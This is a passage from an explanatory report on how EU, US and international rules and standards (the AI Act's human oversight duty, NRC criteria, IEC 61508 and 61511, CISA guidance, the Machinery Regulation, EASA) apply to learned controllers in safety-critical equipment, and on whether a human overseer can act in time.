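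Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A large company that breaches either requirement can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates hold whether or not the standards are ready.

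AI already on sale by then is exempt from the duty unless its maker significantly changes the design. The European Union applies this exemption to each type and model, so a company that first sells an insulin controller model in July 2028 can keep selling identical units for years. It is unclear when retraining counts as a significant change, so a manufacturer could have a legal reason not to fix a known weakness in an old model.

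### Which systems Article 14 reaches

The most important category for a learned controller is the *safety component*. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm, as with a camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. For example, an AI that times the closing of lift doors may exist only to make the lift efficient, but it qualifies because a malfunction could injure a passenger.

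The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and automation. Under the next paragraph, the exclusion doesn't apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a developer can't qualify for it just by describing a controller as an energy saver.

A safety component in a product meets the Act's test only if the product itself must be assessed by an outside body. The Act divides product laws into two groups. Article 14 applies directly to products under the first group. For products under the second, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's laws.

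| What the AI is part of | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Insulin pump, lift or pressure vessel | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if the AI is a safety component and the product needs outside assessment |
| Road traffic control, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes, from 2 December 2027, if the AI is a safety component |
| Car, train or aircraft | No; transport laws are to take up the Act's requirements |
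| Factory robot or other machinery | No, since July 2026; the Commission has to write matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 therefore won't apply directly to several kinds of equipment where people have the least time to act. A distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi would be hard to classify if it were in Europe, because chemical production is not on the list of infrastructure and a controller that an owner adds to an existing plant may not be part of any product that needs outside assessment.

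ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Read literally, this covers an AI fire alarm at a power station but not the AI that runs the station. However, the recital is not binding, and the Act's own definition includes components whose failure endangers people, which would probably cover the AI that runs the station.

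The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). An AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is in scope, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. Some of the other distinctions are harder to follow. An AI that looks for anomalies in a power grid's data is in scope if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check, and a grid company could reasonably describe the same product either way.

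A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is also out of scope, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. This gives owners a useful incentive to keep those systems, since doing so may let them avoid the duties that come with high-risk AI. But the tool can still create more situations in which the safety systems have to act, and if the AI isn't high-risk, the Act does not require anyone to estimate how often that happens.

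### The human in US rules

For decades, US nuclear law has allowed only people with an operator's licence from the NRC to manipulate a reactor's controls, and has required one of them to be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Anyone who wants to operate other equipment that affects the reactor's power needs that operator's knowledge and consent. These rules are binding, and they were written for people at a control panel. A learned controller that turned the control drums of an unattended microreactor would need an exemption or a new rule. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Part 57, a proposed NRC rule for microreactors, anticipates autonomous operation.

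For other industrial plants, the most direct advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and partners in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI "without a human in the loop". They warn that when AI influences control directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

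A person who needs ten seconds to check a command can approve 360 an hour, but a controller that sends one command a second produces 3,600. The person can realistically approve only less frequent decisions, such as new targets or changes to the control logic. For AI that rewrites control logic, CISA suggests using thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in at particular points. This is sensible, but the person then responds to alarms instead of approving actions, and HSE typically assumes that someone responding to an alarm fails one time in ten.

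### An independent safeguard

General Design Criterion 24 of the NRC's regulations requires US nuclear power plants to separate protection systems from control systems, though it allows some sharing. If any single component of the control system fails, or any single component that both systems use, the remaining protection system must still meet "all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements". The criterion also limits connections between the two systems so that these connections do not significantly impair safety.

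Suppose, for example, that a reactor's protection system has three pressure sensors and trips the reactor when two of them read high, and that the controller uses one of the same sensors. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller lets the pressure climb, and the sensor can't help trigger a trip. The other two sensors still could, but the NRC also expects the protection system to work despite one further failure, which would leave only one working sensor, too few to trip the reactor. With four sensors, the same two failures leave two that work, and the reactor trips. The designer therefore has to add a fourth sensor or give the controller its own.

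The NRC also requires newer plants to follow IEEE 603, an engineering standard. If a single event could cause the control system to create a situation that requires protective action, and also disable the protection meant to respond, the standard requires the plant to have other equipment that the same event cannot disable.

Neither rule mentions AI, but both cover it because they apply to any control system. Criterion 24 would work well against a learned controller that misreads a sensor. It would work less well against one that often drives the reactor towards its limits, because it does not limit how often the control system may require the protection system to act. The criterion formally applies to water-cooled power reactors and serves as guidance for other types.

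Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the GURU system, argue that nuclear, aviation and space authorities have converged on the same pattern, in which the learned component is subject to an independent check and a human can override it. Their summary says that official guidance "now requires this pattern", but in the body of the paper they acknowledge that their sources include a proposed rule, concept papers, an unfinished standard and academic research. Agreement among such documents is a good sign of where regulation is heading, but most of them don't yet require anything.

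### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

IEC 61508 does the same job for most other industries, and IEC 61511 adapts it to chemical plants and similar processes. Under IEC 61508, an owner who does not want to treat the ordinary controller as safety equipment has to keep it separate from the safety equipment. If one computer runs both safety and non-safety software, all of it counts as safety software unless the designer shows that the non-safety part cannot interfere with the safety part. Without that proof, anyone who put a neural network on the same processor as the trip logic would have to show that the network met the trip's safety integrity level (SIL).

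IEC 61511 does not let a safety function use a sensor, valve or other device whose failure could cause a demand on that function, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. In the invented column, the pressure sensor developed a dangerous fault once in 200 years, the relief valve failed one time in 100, and the owner accepted one burst in 100,000 years. If the AI, the alarm and the interlock all used that one sensor, a dangerous sensor fault would leave only the relief valve to prevent a burst. The burst rate from this cause alone would be 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 a year, five times the target.

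Both standards are voluntary, but they have legal weight in many places. US workplace safety law requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to follow generally accepted good engineering practice, and the regulator has recognised the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. In Britain, HSE uses IEC 61511 as its benchmark. An owner who does not follow the standard may therefore have to show that another method is as safe.

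CISA and its partners recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so. They also recommend that plants add the AI's failure modes to their safety and emergency procedures. Because the fallback keeps the plant running and may share equipment with the AI, it is not a protection system. A plant like Yokkaichi, where the fallback is manual control, could technically follow this advice and still have a weak fallback.

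### The Machinery Regulation after the Omnibus

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robots, presses and similar equipment, but not cars, aircraft or machinery for nuclear use whose failure could release radioactivity. A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazard. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This comes close to legally requiring a hard-coded limit.

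The regulation also requires control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep the machine within its defined task and space, and to let people correct the machine at all times. If a learned system with such behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights the manufacturer froze before sale. If it doesn't, many learned safety detectors could avoid this assessment.

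Under the original rules, AI in machinery would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery into the Act's second group of product laws, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, presents the change in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* as a way to avoid overlapping rules.

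Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the result a regulatory gap and attributes it to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The criticism is only partly convincing, because the Machinery Regulation's rules apply from January 2027, while the AI Act's product requirements would not have started before August 2028 under the new timetable. The Commission still has to write the text, so nobody can yet check whether it will give factory workers the protection that Article 14 would have given. A delay would be a real problem, because the Act's requirements will no longer be there as a backstop.

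### Evidence about the AI

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test the system, keep logs and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Its rules on retraining are lenient. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

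Functional-safety standards were slow to address learned software. In a table of recommended techniques, the 2010 standard IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. This advice covers only fault correction and does not ban learned controllers, but the standard gives engineers no method for showing that a neural network meets a SIL.

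ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, classifies uses of AI by their connection with the safety function. At one end, the AI is part of the function and can decide by itself. In the middle, the AI is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, for example by causing more demands on it. At the other end, the AI is separated enough from the function that the designer expects it to have no effect. The AI at Yokkaichi probably belongs in the middle, because its errors would place demands on the column's interlocks.

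The report then sorts AI technology into three classes by whether existing safety standards can handle it. Models in the first class, which includes some simple ones, can go through the normal process. For the second, engineers can list the properties the model needs and find methods to support each one. For the third, no known set of methods is enough. A small network with a few inputs might fall into the second class, while a large language model that decides when to trip the system would almost certainly fall into the third.

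TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, guidance and worked examples in three parts. All three were still drafts in 2025. Once published, it will rank below a full international standard, and companies won't have to follow it unless a regulator or customer asks for it.

CISA's guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. It also notes that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. A language model that answers a technician's question from the manuals is not making a safety decision in this sense.

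### Aviation

Aircraft software normally has to meet a standard that requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, because no individual weight implements a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny to the data and the training. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data cover them, and estimates how well the model will perform on cases outside its training data. In flight, a monitor checks whether the inputs are within the defined conditions.

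EASA's second guidance paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, but not yet more autonomous systems. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications. The guidance paper is not binding, but a company seeking approval for a learned component has good reason to follow it, since EASA decides on the approval. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

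The industry's own process standard is called ARP6983 at the American body SAE and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Grosvenor and colleagues described it in 2026 as still in development. Its first edition is due to cover models that developers train before delivery and then freeze, so it would leave out controllers that keep learning in flight.

### Whether the human can act in time

Article 14 requires a person who can oversee the AI "effectively", but it sets no time limit and no test of the overseer. A developer could supply a clear screen, a stop button and a training course and appear to comply, even if the AI can cause harm in half a second. The operator in Tempe had the training, the instructions and the controls to stop the car, but the alert left her only 0.2 seconds to react. A stop button is also of little use when the system cannot reach a safe state.

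Making a person responsible for safety is easier than giving them enough time to act. When the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced its first AI system for managing airspace in September 2026, air traffic controllers remained responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to Grosvenor and colleagues. Controllers are therefore accountable for a collision, but someone still has to measure whether they would notice a bad suggestion from the system in time.

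The AI Act's lack of a time limit for human oversight is understandable, because the same article covers AI that screens job applicants and AI that shuts down pressure vessels, and no single limit would suit both. A regulator could also read "effectively" as meaning in time, and the European standards bodies are drafting a standard that covers human oversight. But lawmakers and regulators have been much more specific in older rules written for one kind of machine.

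United Nations Regulation 157 sets binding conditions for cars that keep their lane automatically while the driver does not watch the road. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, for example because they have fallen asleep, the car may begin to stop no sooner than ten seconds after the request, except in certain emergencies. Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' pooled studies. The car must also check that the driver is available and make an emergency manoeuvre by itself if a collision is imminent.

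Under the NRC's guidance for reviewing nuclear plants, a plant that wants to count a manual action as a backup for its digital protection system has to compare the time available with the time the operators need, leave a margin, and confirm the result with crews on a simulator. The guidance is not binding, but a plant that skipped this licensing test would have to justify the manual action to the NRC in some other way.

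Article 9 of the AI Act could already support the same test. It requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. A developer who relies on a human to prevent harm could set a threshold for that human, for example that 95 out of 100 trained operators stop a simulated fault before it becomes dangerous. However, the article does not clearly require developers to test the overseer as well as the software. The Commission could close much of this gap by stating in its guidelines that the requirement covers both, although the courts would ultimately decide what the law means.
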